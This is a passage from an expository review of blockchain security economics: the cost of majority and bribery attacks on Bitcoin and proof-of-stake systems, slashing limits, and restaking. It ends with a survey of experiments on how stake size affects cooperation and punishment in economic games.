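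An attacker can also aim to cause a collapse, because someone who has bet on a lower price makes money when the currency crashes. Budish reports that outstanding Bitcoin futures on the major cryptocurrency exchanges were worth about $24 billion in April 2024. If the currency is easier to destroy, an attacker loses more on its chips but can make more by betting against the currency.

Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024), in *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, point out another weakness. A crash hurts every miner, including those who took no part in the attack, so the prospect of one gives a small miner little reason to refuse a bribe. Suppose a miner owns chips worth $1 million and thinks its decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of determining whether the attack succeeds. Joining adds only $1,000 to its expected losses, so a slightly larger bribe is enough. If every miner reasoned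 this way, an attacker could hire half of the $12.5 billion fleet for a little over $6 million.

The attacker could instead lose its capital if the protocol confiscates it or a court punishes the attacker. Only some proof-of-stake protocols can confiscate capital, and only within limits.

### Mining that does useful work

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) studies blockchains in which miners' computations also produce something customers want, such as the output of AI models. Pass wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, and a blockchain called the Pearl Network already uses this approach. The approach could make mining less wasteful, but the worry is that customers would end up paying for attacks.

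Suppose it costs $1 to run a processor for the duration of one block. The processor could produce one unit of AI output, which sells for $1, or one unit of mining power. If it produces both at once, it makes about 0.77 units of each. The AI output then sells for about 77 cents, so the miner has to recover only the other 23 cents from mining.

Cheaper mining attracts more miners, who supply a million units of mining power when the block reward is $300,000. An attacker needs half that power, which takes 650,000 processors at a net cost of 23 cents each, or $150,000 per block. On an ordinary blockchain with the same reward, miners would supply only 300,000 units. An attacker would need 150,000 processors at $1 each, which also comes to $150,000. Free entry offsets the lower cost of mining, so the cost of an attack still depends on the reward.

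Pass assumes that the attacker cannot cash in any block rewards, for instance because the currency has crashed. If the attacker could cash them in at full value, the net cost would be zero, as it is for Bitcoin.

The stock cost may be smaller than Bitcoin's, because processors that run AI models would still be useful if the blockchain failed. If only some of the world's processors are mining, an attacker could also switch others it already owns to mining. Pass replies that miners stand to lose their coins as well as their hardware, and estimates that Bitcoin miners hold about $50 billion in coins and $20 billion in chips. That potential loss would deter existing miners from attacking, but an outsider need not own any coins.

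### Reversing an attack

If users noticed an attack on Bitcoin, they could agree to ignore the attacker's chain and continue from the last honest block. They could also change the hash function so the attacker's chips no longer worked. Leshno and colleagues think this prospect helps explain why nobody has attacked Bitcoin or Ethereum, since an attacker would gain little from an attack that users would reverse.

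Budish accepts that such a response would make attacks harder, but it depends on a group of trusted people, which Nakamoto wanted Bitcoin to do without. A new hash function would make honest miners' chips worthless as well. Mining would then move to hardware with other uses, and a second attacker would face only the flow cost. Budish also doubts that a large bank would want to rely on the Bitcoin community to decide whether it gets back billions of dollars.

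The bank could go to court instead. Budish agrees this might work, because the police could trace the attacker and recover the money. But the blockchain would then depend on outside enforcement, and he asks what it can do without any.

Another proposal, by Moroz and colleagues, is for the victim to counterattack. The victim assembles its own majority and extends the original chain until it overtakes the attacker's, which restores the payment. An attacker who expects this has less reason to begin. Budish finds the reasoning valid, but the defense requires every large user of Bitcoin to be able to mount a majority attack at very short notice.

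Leshno and colleagues propose building the community's response into the protocol. Under Bitcoin's rules, a computer switches to any chain with more work behind it, even if that cancels payments it has already accepted. In their protocol, a computer waits long enough to check whether any other computer has received a conflicting record before it finalises a payment, and it never reverses a finalised payment. They prove that even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't make honest computers disagree about finalised payments, as long as messages between those computers arrive within a known time.

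This hard commitment device removes the option of double spending, however large the prize. An attacker can still halt the network. People outside the protocol then have to help restart it, and Leshno and colleagues prove that some such help is unavoidable. Helping with a restart is a smaller task than deciding who owns a disputed fortune, but Budish questions what the open design adds if it needs an outside authority in an emergency. Halting the network could also become more tempting as the stakes grow, since someone who had bet against the currency might profit from a long outage.

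### Why law is cheaper

In Budish's account, society pays a fixed cost for police and courts, and the threat of punishment then deters fraud in a huge number of transactions. Courts don't have to spend more every time someone makes a larger payment. The same police can protect many banks, as long as robbers don't attack all of them on the same day.

A legal system that costs 100 a year and protects payments of 10,000 costs 1% of those payments. If payments grow to 100,000 and the legal system stays the same size, it costs 0.1%. On a blockchain where the gain from an attack grows along with payments, the cost of security as a percentage of payments would not fall.

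Budish roughly estimates that trust in the United States costs at most about 0.1% of the amount that changes hands in financial transactions. Police, prisons and courts cost about $300 billion a year, and the financial industry adds about $800 billion in value, for a total of $1.1 trillion. Financial transactions come to at least $1 quadrillion a year. The true percentage is probably lower, since much of the $1.1 trillion has nothing to do with preventing fraud.

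The comparison favours the law because the court in Budish's model always knows who cheated and can impose a large fine. Real courts make mistakes and may never find an anonymous attacker in another country, so the law's advantage is greatest when the parties are identifiable and within a court's reach.

Repeated dealings also cost little once the relationship exists, but in finance they are rarely enough to prevent cheating. A firm that earns $1,000 for handling $1 million would have to expect about a thousand such transactions before its future fees matched what it could steal. Budish concludes that high-value finance usually needs law and collateral as well. A bank's collateral costs less than 1% of its value per year because the assets keep earning a return, but someone has to be able to seize them.

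### When honest mining stops paying

All of this assumes that miners follow the rules unless someone assembles a majority. Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016), in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward*, show that small miners may also have reasons to break them. Part of the miners' reward is new bitcoins, and this part halves about every four years. It fell to 3.125 bitcoins per block in April 2024 and will reach zero around 2140. Miners will then earn only transaction fees, which vary from block to block.

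Suppose the latest block contains 100 in fees, and users have since offered another 5. A miner could follow the rules, add a new block and collect 5. She could instead try to replace the latest block with one that takes 55 and leaves 50 for the next miner. The next miner may prefer to build on her block, because the original leaves only 5. Carlsten and colleagues call this undercutting.

If the honest block is certain to be accepted and earns 5, while a successful undercut earns 55, undercutting pays when its chance of success is above 5/55, or about 9%. If every block also carried a fixed reward of 1,000, the payoffs would be 1,005 and 1,055, and undercutting would need a chance of success above about 95%. The fixed reward keeps miners honest because undercutting would risk a large, certain payment for a small extra gain.

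Undercutting fails if all the other miners stay with the first block they saw. But when two blocks are tied, a miner can earn more by choosing the one that leaves more fees unclaimed, and Carlsten and colleagues expect some miners to do this. In some of their simulations, miners then undercut each other more and more aggressively. Carlsten and colleagues also prove that a stable outcome can exist, in which miners leave some of the available fees unclaimed and the backlog of payments keeps growing.

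Fees can also weaken protection against a majority attack. Just after a block has claimed all the fees, miners have nothing left to earn and may switch off their machines until more fees arrive. An attacker then has less honest computing power to beat. Discarded blocks have a similar effect, because they waste honest work. Leshno and colleagues note that small miners' manipulations cannot reverse settled payments while most of the computing power is honest, so the danger is that these manipulations make a majority easier for an attacker to obtain.

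The 2016 model assumes that every block has room for all waiting payments. When blocks are full, fees are left over for the next miner, so miners have less reason to undercut. Carlsten and colleagues found that 702 of 1,000 recent Bitcoin blocks were full, but fees still varied widely among those blocks. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) also criticises the assumption of unlimited space, but it cites evidence that the share of computing power a miner needs to profit from breaking the rules falls as the fixed reward is halved.

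The problem may arise before 2140. On blockchains that host financial markets, whoever decides the order of transactions can profit from it, for example by buying just before a large order pushes up the price. Daian and colleagues (2019) studied this profit, now known as extractable value, in *Flash Boys 2.0*. Trading programs compete for it by offering very high fees, which can make a single block worth far more than usual. According to *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025), these jumps in value make undercutting viable even while miners receive a fixed reward.

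In a related strategy, selfish mining, a miner temporarily keeps new blocks secret so that others waste their work. Weinberg (2025), in *Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards*, models fixed rewards, ordinary fees and occasional fee spikes together. A miner who takes all three into account can profit from one form of selfish mining with about 22% less computing power than a miner who considers only the fixed reward. For example, a threshold of 30% of the network's computing power would fall to about 23%.

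Bitcoin's miners do not seem to have reached this point yet. Lee (2026), in *Bitcoin After Block Rewards*, finds no large-scale departure from honest mining around the 2024 halving. But in Lee's model, once there is no fixed reward, even a very small fraction of transaction fees could be enough to make miners deviate. Lee proposes a base fee, a minimum fee and a block size limit that adjusts to demand, which together increase the temptation that honest mining can withstand.

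Another proposal, in *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains*, is to put part of each block's fees into a shared fund that pays miners gradually over many later blocks. Miners would then have less to gain from stealing a high-fee block and less reason to switch off their machines after one. But the fund would not raise the average reward, so a network whose reward was too low to deter a majority attack would still need more money from its users.

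## Theory: deposits that are confiscated after cheating

An attacker's Bitcoin mining machines lose their value only if the currency collapses, which also ruins honest miners and coin holders. Proof of stake can punish more precisely, because slashing takes only the deposits of validators who cheat. When slashing works, an attack costs the attacker a stock of capital. In Budish's Bitcoin example, that same change made security about 2,500 times cheaper.

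### How slashing catches a cheat

Suppose validators have deposited 90 units in total, and a block becomes final once validators holding 60 units, two-thirds of the total, have signed it. An attacker who wants to spend the same coins twice needs two conflicting blocks to become final, one for each payment. Together, the blocks need signatures backed by 120 units, but only 90 are deposited, so validators holding at least 30 units must have signed both.

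Signing both blocks breaks the rules, and nobody can forge a validator's signature, so a validator's signatures on both blocks prove that it cheated. The protocol then confiscates the deposit of every validator that signed both. The attacker loses at least 30 units, and honest validators, who signed only one block, lose nothing.

An attack worth less than 30 units therefore seems unprofitable. In the incentive constraint, detection is certain and the deposit at risk is 30. But if applications on the blockchain come to hold 50 units that an attacker could steal, the attack gains 50 and costs 30, so slashing fails to deter it even if every part of the punishment works. Total deposits would have to rise to 150 units for the third that is confiscated to be worth 50.

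Like Bitcoin's mining rewards, deposits can lag behind the gain from cheating because their value rises with the price of the blockchain's own currency, but not when people use the blockchain to hold more digital dollars. Tas, Tse and colleagues (2022), in *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security*, point out that the penalty can never exceed the value of the staked coins. A new blockchain with a cheap currency therefore has difficulty protecting valuable applications, and an established one becomes easier to attack when its currency loses value.

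The protocol could put more of the deposits at risk by requiring more signatures. If each block needed signatures from validators with 81 of the 90 units, two conflicting blocks could both be approved only if validators with at least 72 units signed both. But then anyone with slightly more than 9 units could stop the blockchain by refusing to sign.

### When the protocol can punish only the guilty

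Budish and colleagues call the property that slashing aims for "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse". They call an attack cheap if the attacker suffers no economic harm after making two conflicting records final. They call it expensive due to collapse if the attacker suffers only because the currency or the mining hardware loses its value for everyone. A protocol has the property that slashing aims for if every attack that makes conflicting records final leads to a punishment that harms the attacker and spares honest participants. It also trivially has the property against an attacker too small to create conflicting records.

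Whether a protocol can have this property depends on how reliably messages travel and whether honest participants stay online.

| Messages between honest participants | Honest participants with resources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive within a known time | May go offline | Impossible if the attacker has at least 1/2 of the resources |
| May suffer delays of unknown length | Always online | Impossible if the attacker has at least 1/3 of the resources |
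| Arrive within a known time | Always online | Possible if the attacker has less than 2/3 of the deposits |

In both impossible cases, an attacker large enough to create conflicting records is also large enough to avoid a targeted punishment. The impossibility result for participants who may go offline covers Bitcoin and proof-of-stake blockchains that follow a longest-chain rule. It holds because two groups with equal resources that never hear from each other must each assume that the other has gone offline and carry on alone. A malicious group can keep its record secret and publish it later. A newcomer then sees two complete records and can't tell which group hid its record. Any rule that punished the guilty group here would punish the innocent one if their roles were reversed.

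When message delays are unpredictable, the attacker can deal separately with two honest groups that can't reach each other. In the 90-unit example, each group has 30 units and the attacker has 30. The attacker tells each group that it has heard nothing from the other and signs a different block with each, so both blocks reach 60 units. By the time the honest groups' messages get through, the attacker may have sold its coins and left, so even a collapse of the currency would not hurt it.

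Even where confiscation is possible, it requires more than a rule against signing twice. Budish and colleagues explain that the conflict must leave proof of who cheated, that all honest participants must receive this proof before the attacker can cash out, and that they must then agree on a new record without the confiscated deposits. A standard protocol with two rounds of voting can fail to spread the proof in time, but the researchers show that three rounds are enough. The deposits must also stay locked for longer than the worst delay, which could be days or weeks if participants have to contact each other outside the network.

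The two-thirds limit exists because honest validators must be able to outvote the attacker after the attack in order to punish it. An attacker with 55 of the 90 units has to incriminate at least 30 of them to make conflicting blocks final. That leaves 60 units, of which the attacker has at most 25, so honest validators can outvote it and carry out the punishment. An attacker with 65 units would still have 35 of the remaining 60, enough to outvote the honest validators.

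Even below two-thirds, the property guarantees only that the attacker loses something. An attacker with 55 units that loses 30 and steals 50 still gains 20.

### Leaving before the punishment

An attacker with 60 of the 90 units can make blocks final without anyone else's signature, including blocks that return its deposits. Budish explains that it can withdraw those deposits before the blockchain confirms any transaction that confiscates them. Budish and colleagues use a result by Tas and colleagues to show that if a protocol keeps working against every attacker below one-third, it can't guarantee targeted punishment of an attacker with two-thirds or more. This is true even if all the participants are known and every message arrives on time.

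Tas and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to smaller attackers. In their definition, a protocol has "slashable safety" if, whenever conflicting records appear, every observer can identify at least a minimum number of guilty validators before those validators withdraw their deposits. Observers must also never have proof against an honest validator. They prove that without an outside source of trust, no proof-of-stake protocol can have slashable safety, for any minimum above zero, and also guarantee that it will process transactions within a finite time.

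Former validators keep their old signing keys. After withdrawing their deposits, they can sign a different history starting from a date when they held a majority. An observer who arrives later can't tell which history is real, and the validators who provably broke the rules have no deposits left to confiscate. Budish and colleagues get a more favourable result partly because they limit the attacker's share of the deposits, whereas Tas and colleagues assume that every validator who leaves may turn malicious.

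In practice, newcomers ask people they trust which history is real. Reaching agreement this way is slow, so blockchains hold deposits for some time after a validator asks to leave. In 2022 Tas and colleagues put the delay at about 13 days for Ethereum, 14 for Avalanche and 21 for blockchains in the Cosmos network. Their proposal, Babylon, records regular checkpoints on Bitcoin so that anyone can see which history came first. They estimate that this would cut the delay to under five hours and cost less than $10,000 a year.

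*Bitcoin Staking* (2024) proposes holding the deposits on Bitcoin's blockchain. If they were held on the blockchain they secure, an attacker could borrow coins, deposit them, cheat, and then use its control of that blockchain to withdraw the coins and repay the loan. Holding the deposits on Bitcoin prevents this, but they are then only as safe as Bitcoin. The design also relies on a committee with at least one honest member.

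### Stopping the system

Someone who wants to stop a blockchain, rather than rewrite it, needs only slightly more than a third of the deposits and doesn't have to sign anything. Because a silent validator may have lost its internet connection rather than cheated, Ethereum takes its money slowly at first and faster as the silence continues. Budish calculated what a halt would cost, as a percentage of the honest validators' deposits, under these rules and if Ethereum required signatures from 90% of deposits instead of two-thirds.

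| Length of halt | Cost under the two-thirds rule | Cost under a 90% rule |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Two days | 0.37% | 0.08% |
| One week | 4.68% | 1.04% |
| Two weeks | 20.53% | 4.56% |

Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, put Ethereum's deposits at about $115 billion. If the attacker holds a third of that, honest validators hold about $77 billion, so a one-day halt costs roughly $70 million and a one-week halt $3.6 billion. If banks began to settle much larger sums on Ethereum, an attacker could gain more by stopping payments on a day of financial panic, but the halt would not cost more, because its cost depends on the deposits and the penalty schedule.

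### Willing accomplices

A group with two-thirds of the deposits would probably consist of many validators, who would first have to find each other. The usual argument for slashing is that it makes this search risky. A validator that signed two conflicting blocks to see whether others followed would lose its deposit, whereas without slashing it would lose nothing if they didn't follow.

Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) prove in *Too Late to Slash* that this argument can fail. In their model, honest validators always follow the rules, rational ones maximise their own payoff, and no validator knows which of the others are rational. The "monopoly threshold" is the smallest share of voting power that lets a coalition both make conflicting blocks final and decide which transactions enter the record. In the 90-unit example the threshold is 60, because each block needs signatures from validators with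 60 units of voting power.

Their central theorem states that it is an equilibrium for every rational validator to be willing to join an attack. If the rational validators fall short of the threshold, no attack happens and they lose nothing. If they reach it, the attack succeeds, each of them gains and none loses a deposit. The result holds for any gain above zero, however large the deposits are.

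A penalty takes effect only once it appears in a final block, and the coalition decides what final blocks contain, so the probability of punishment is zero even if everyone can see who cheated. With a gain of 1 from cheating and a deposit of 100, the expected loss is 0 × 100 = 0, and it is still 0 if the deposit is raised to 10,000. Ordinary collateral works better because the borrower doesn't control the court that seizes it.

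In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour alone, so the theorem doesn't imply that validators will attack. Universal honesty is also an equilibrium as long as no validator reaches the threshold alone, because one validator willing to attack achieves nothing if the rest are honest. But a rational validator risks nothing by being willing to attack, and it gains if enough others are willing too.

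The idealised model assumes that the set of validators and their voting power stay fixed during the attack, transactions are free, tying up capital costs nothing, and every step finishes on time. Chung and Liu-Zhang also prove versions in which the protocol rewards informers or punishes preparations for an attack, but these need further assumptions.

The theorem's most important omission is that an attack may lower the currency's price. Suppose each member of the coalition has a deposit of 100 and would gain 1 from the attack. If the news lowers the price by 2% before they can sell, each loses 2 to gain 1. If the price falls by 30%, each must gain more than 30 to profit. A price fall therefore restores a deterrent that grows with the deposits, and it matters most for the very small gains that make the theorem striking. But it also harms honest holders, which slashing was meant to avoid, and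 Budish and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that double spending crashes a currency. An attacker could also profit from the fall by betting on it.

The model also leaves out punishment from outside the protocol. Users could agree on a new version of the record without the attackers' coins, or a court could order the attackers to pay. Chung and Liu-Zhang think this may be the only effective remedy after such an attack. Ethereum's documentation, which Budish quotes, lists only two real defences against an attacker with two-thirds of the deposits: the cost of acquiring them and an agreement among users to abandon the attacker's chain.

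### Paying members to betray the coalition

*STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026) proposes a protocol that gives cheats' deposits to coalition members who expose them. It needs slightly more than a third of the participants to be honest, so the coalition must stay below two-thirds. Members who would attack regardless of profit must also make up less than a third of all participants. The two results don't conflict, because *Too Late to Slash* concerns coalitions large enough to block the punishment.

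The deposits can be small relative to the money at stake. If $q$ is the probability that an attempt to separate honest participants from each other succeeds, each participant's deposit must exceed $q^2$ times the money they can spend. This holds even if the attackers use their gains to bribe others. With $q = 0.1$, a participant who can spend $1,000 needs a deposit of more than $10. With $q = 0.001$, a participant who can spend $1 billion needs more than $1,000.

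The deposit still has to grow in proportion to the money at stake, and $q$ may rise too, because an attacker with a larger prize can spend more on disrupting the network. If this raised $q$ from 0.001 to 0.1, the necessary deposit would be 10,000 times larger. The calculation also includes only what attackers gain by spending the same money several times, not what they might earn by betting against the currency.

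### Small and careless violators

Slashing works well against a validator with 1 of the 90 units. If it signs two conflicting blocks, the others can record the evidence and take its deposit. Many violations are accidents, and Chung and Liu-Zhang accept that slashing may be useful against carelessness. A common mistake is to run the same validator key on more than one program, which can lead the programs to sign different blocks. The penalty gives operators a reason to prevent this, which matters because many validators could split the record if they made the same mistake at once.

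Slashing also deters some large attackers. As long as messages arrive on time, an attacker with between 30 and 60 units loses at least 30 if it makes conflicting blocks final. It needs 60 to escape punishment. On Ethereum, this raises the deposits needed for an unpunished attack from about $38 billion to about $77 billion.

But an attacker that escapes punishment gets this money back, so the requirement limits who can attack without making the attack expensive. An outsider would have to buy the coins, which would push up their price. Existing validators own them already, and Soóki-Tóth and colleagues report that the largest staking organisation, Lido, controls about 23.9% of Ethereum's deposits. The protection therefore depends on how many separate parties would have to cooperate. A record of slashing only small or careless validators is weak evidence about this protection, because validators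 who would join a two-thirds coalition for a large enough prize have no reason to break the rules before the coalition exists.

### Bribes for behaviour that nobody can punish

Slashing makes bribery more expensive if the bribed act is punishable, because the bribe has to cover the lost deposit. Chung and Liu-Zhang cite a 2023 argument by Kannan and Deb that slashing raises the cost of bribery to at least a third of all deposits. That figure assumes the protocol can carry out the penalty.

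A briber can avoid the problem by paying for actions that don't lead to confiscation. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues built and tested contracts that automatically pay Ethereum validators to depart from the protocol in ways that don't trigger slashing. For example, a validator who votes once, but for the wrong block, loses only the small reward for a correct vote. None of the $115 billion in deposits is at risk, so a bribe slightly larger than the lost reward is enough. The researchers calculate that replacing one recent block would cost less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, in every case where the attack succeeds.

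The attack works only if enough validators accept bribes, and it can replace only a block that is not yet final. A merchant who waits for finality is safe from it, but a single recent block can be worth much more than $334 to someone who profits from the order of transactions. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest making blocks final almost immediately, paying more for correct votes and rewarding people who expose bribery.

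Gaining lasting influence costs far more. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues also consider a briber with 23.9% of the deposits who pays other validators to leave until the briber's share reaches 33%, enough to threaten a halt. The briber would have to pay about 318,000 validators 9.23 ether each, more than $10 billion in total at 2025 prices. The extra staking income would not cover this, so the briber would need another source of profit.

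A briber may be able to change the result of a vote without paying anything. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes Andrew Miller's idea for manipulating systems that settle questions of fact by majority vote. Suppose each voter receives 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. Telling the truth pays as long as voters expect others to tell it too. A briber then promises 11 to anyone who votes for a false answer and ends up in the minority. Lying now pays 11 instead of 10 if most people tell the truth, and 10 instead of nothing if most people lie, so it is the better choice either way. If everyone follows this reasoning, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing.

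Deposits make this harder without preventing it. If voters in a narrow minority can lose a deposit of 100, the briber has to raise the promised payment from 11 to more than 110. With 1,000 voters, at most 499 can end up in the minority, so the briber may need to show that it could pay about 55,000, although it would still pay nothing if the bribe works. Buterin suggests people might be content to assume no attacker is that rich. A larger prize makes that assumption less safe because it gives wealthy parties more reason to try.

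The same reasoning applies to miners choosing between two versions of Bitcoin's record, yet Buterin notes that proof of work has survived. One of his explanations is that enough people may act on principle to make attackers doubt they would succeed. In the example without deposits, if 600 of the 1,000 voters refuse to lie and the other 400 accept the bribe, the briber pays 4,400 and the true answer still wins.

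### Deposits that secure several services

Restaking protocols let one deposit secure several services. They held more than $20 billion in January 2026, according to *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake* (Mamageishvili and Sudakov, 2025). *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden) gives an example in which three validators corrupt four services together, gaining 4 units and losing 3 in confiscated deposits.

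They also calculate how much of a safety margin such a network needs. Suppose the deposits lost in any possible attack exceed the profit by at least a fraction $\gamma$, and an accident such as a software error then destroys a fraction $\psi$ of all deposits. The accident may make new attacks profitable, and those attacks may lead to others. The total fraction of deposits lost, including the accident, is at most

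$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)\psi$$

With a margin of 10%, an accident that destroys 0.1% of deposits can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1%. The margin shrinks quickly as the services grow. If the deposits at risk are 110 and the profit from an attack is 100, the margin is 10%. If the profit rises to 109, an attack would still lose money, but the margin is below 1% and the same accident could lead to a loss of 11%. A network can therefore become fragile well before attacking it is profitable.

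A service can't solve this problem just by attracting more deposits for itself. Durvasula and Roughgarden describe three validators with deposits of 1 unit each and three services that an attacker would gain 1 unit each from corrupting. Every validator secures two services, and each service is backed by deposits of 2. If one validator disappears, the other two can corrupt all three services, gaining 3 and losing their deposits of 2.

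*Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) proves that checking a network for such attacks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. EigenLayer provides a quick test, and any network that passes it is safe. But Mamageishvili and Sudakov prove that such a network could divide its deposits among the services and be just as safe, so reusing deposits saves it no capital.

Networks that fail the quick test can still be safe and require less capital than separate deposits. In one of Mamageishvili and Sudakov's examples, two validators with deposits of 2 units each secure services worth 1 and 3, while separate deposits would require at least 1 more unit. If both validators attack both services, they gain 4 and lose 4, so the network has no safety margin. In theory, the savings can grow with the square root of the number of validators, but with the attack thresholds that most services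 use, the savings stay below a small fixed multiple of the original deposits.

*Elastic Restaking Networks* finds that networks are often more robust if validators can choose how much of their deposit to commit to each service. Validators can also pose as several people. Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025) prove in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* that no slashing rule can prevent both attacks that use several false identities and attacks in which a validator keeps some of its identities out of the fraud.

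## Experiments with people playing for small and large sums

The models of deposits and repeated dealings leave out conscience, sympathy and anger. Economists have tested whether these motives survive when more money is at stake, typically by having anonymous strangers play a single game for cash. Many people cooperate in these games, even though neither player has a deposit to forfeit or future business to lose. A player who cared only about money would defect whether the stake was one dollar or a million.

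Experiments of this kind show how much people's guilt about breaking a promise adds to a deposit, and whether that addition grows with the sums, but they can't show when a deposit becomes too small. Suppose someone would pay up to 50 to avoid the guilt of breaking a promise. That guilt works like a deposit of 50, and is no longer enough by itself once they could gain more than that. If the guilt instead grows in proportion to the money, it deters them as well at large sums as at small ones.

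Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2017), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, trace the first possibility to a 1993 model by Rabin. He assumed a limit to the satisfaction people get from repaying kindness or unkindness, but no limit to the value of money. The model therefore predicts that people will act selfishly once the stakes are large enough, though it doesn't specify the amount.

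### Raising every payoff

*Does Stake Size matter for Cooperation and Punishment?* (Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, 2006) reports an experiment in which 120 high-school students in Cape Town played a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common pool. Each contributed token paid half a token to every member, including the contributor, so the group gained one token overall but the contributor lost half a token.

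A token was worth 1.5 rand for some students and 7.5 rand for the others, so the 20 tokens were worth about $5 or $25. Casual workers in South Africa earned between 5 and 25 rand an hour at the time. The students contributed 34.4% of their tokens at the lower value and 32.9% at the higher one, a difference that could be due to chance.

They then played again in new groups, and this time students could see what the others had contributed and pay one token to punish another member by taking three away. Contributions were higher, at 41.2% at low stakes and 40.9% at high stakes. Punishing someone you will never play with again brings no money, yet 25% of students did so at low stakes and 17% at high stakes. Kocher and colleagues found no significant difference between the two punishment rates either, but 120 students are too few to rule out a real decline.

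A decline in punishment would matter because the threat was already weak. Someone who kept all 20 tokens gained 10 by doing so. The average student lost about 4.4 tokens to punishment from the other three members at low stakes, and about 2.8 at high stakes. Free-riders lost more than the average because they received most of the punishment, but many of them probably still came out ahead. The gain and the penalty were both in tokens, so raising the value of a token did not change whether a given punishment outweighed the gain from free-riding. Punishment could still fail to deter free-riding at higher stakes if fewer people were willing to pay for it.

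Bargaining experiments give more evidence on that point. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Both get nothing if the offer is rejected, so a responder who turns down an unfair offer gives up money to punish the proposer. In the dictator game, the responder can't reject the offer, so any money the proposer gives away is a gift.

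*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies of these games, with 3,233 participants in total. It excluded studies that used imaginary money or made people earn the sum first. Raising the stakes lowered the share that people offered by 0.02 standard deviations in the ultimatum game, which is almost nothing, and by 0.14 in the dictator game. If dictators' gifts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a drop of 0.14 standard deviations lowers the average gift by about 3 points, for example from 28% to 25% of the sum.

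In the dictator game, giving also fell more in studies with a wider gap between their low and high stakes, but the gap hardly mattered in the ultimatum game. Larney and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect in the ultimatum game because a proposer who offers too little risks losing everything.

That protection depends on responders being willing to reject. In an experiment in northeast India by Andersen and colleagues (2011), the sum to be divided ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees ($0.41 to $410). The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Rejecting an offer of a fifth to punish the proposer meant giving up about 8 cents at the smallest sum and $82, or 320 hours' pay, at the largest. Responders rejected fewer offers as the stakes rose, and proposers offered smaller shares.

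Slonim and Roth had earlier found that responders in Slovakia rejected unfair offers less often at high stakes, but that proposers barely changed what they offered. The largest sum was $48.40, a little over a quarter of an average month's income. An experiment in Indonesia with stakes of up to three months' income had the same result. The willingness to punish therefore seems to weaken at lower sums than fair treatment does. Proposers may not realise at first how low an offer responders would accept. If so, a group could look just as cooperative after its members had stopped enforcing its rules.

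Karagözoğlu and Urhan conclude from their survey that bargaining experiments show no consistent effect of stakes, and they suggest that opposing effects may partly cancel out. A larger sum lowers offers by making fairness more expensive, but it also raises them by giving a cautious proposer more to lose from a rejection. Few of the experimenters measured how rich or how cautious their players were, so the two effects can't be separated in their data.

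Caution may also explain a result from the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson (2005), in *Does stake size matter in trust games*, ran it in rural Bangladesh with sums of up to about 18 days' average income. As the stakes grew, senders sent a smaller share, although most still sent a substantial part, and the share that receivers returned did not fall significantly. Cooperation can therefore shrink even if no one cheats more, because people who can't afford a loss stop taking part.

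### Raising only the gain from cheating

Raising only the reward for cheating is a harder test. It is also closer to the case of a fixed deposit that protects a growing business.

In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) had two players move one after the other. The second player knew whether the first had cooperated, so fear of being exploited can't explain why a second player would defect. The first player's choice was the strongest influence on whether the second cooperated, but second players returned cooperation less often when doing so cost them more. According to *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, by Baader, Gächter and colleagues including Sefton (2022), the experiment doubled only the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, though later researchers have sometimes described the result as an effect of larger stakes.

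Baader and colleagues then changed several payoffs separately. They gave 138 online workers and 152 students eight versions of the sequential game and asked how they would respond to each possible first move. Depending on the payoffs, 27% to 48% of participants were conditional cooperators, who cooperate if and only if the other player does. More than 70% changed their strategy at least once. Participants returned cooperation more often when they had less to gain from betrayal and when betrayal would cost the other player more.

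In a second experiment with 64 games, 12% of second players always took the most money after the first player had cooperated, and 6% always cooperated in return. Most of the others changed their choice depending on the payoffs. Baader and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of all second players gave the other person's earnings significant positive weight, meaning they weighed their own gain against the harm to the other player. Someone who does this can cooperate reliably at one level of temptation and defect at another without any change of character, so their behavior at the first level is weak evidence of what they will do at the second.

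Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, studied the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. They ran three experiments with 1,993 people in total. In the two main ones, players always earned 500 points each if both cooperated. A player who defected on a cooperator earned either 600 or 800, so the gain from defecting was 100 or 300. If both defected, each earned either 200 or 400. The payoff for cooperating with a defector also varied.

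In one experiment, each person played all eight combinations without learning the results between games, while in the other each person played only one. The table shows cooperation rates averaged across games with the same payoff.

| | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from defection is 100 | 41% | 54% | 56% |
| Gain from defection is 300 | 33% | 44% | 55% |
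| Mutual defection pays 200 | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| Mutual defection pays 400 | 32% | 46% | 52% |

Tripling the gain from defection reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points among people who played every game, but made no significant difference among people who played only one. With about 800 people at each level of gain, the experiment would probably have detected a 10-point effect.

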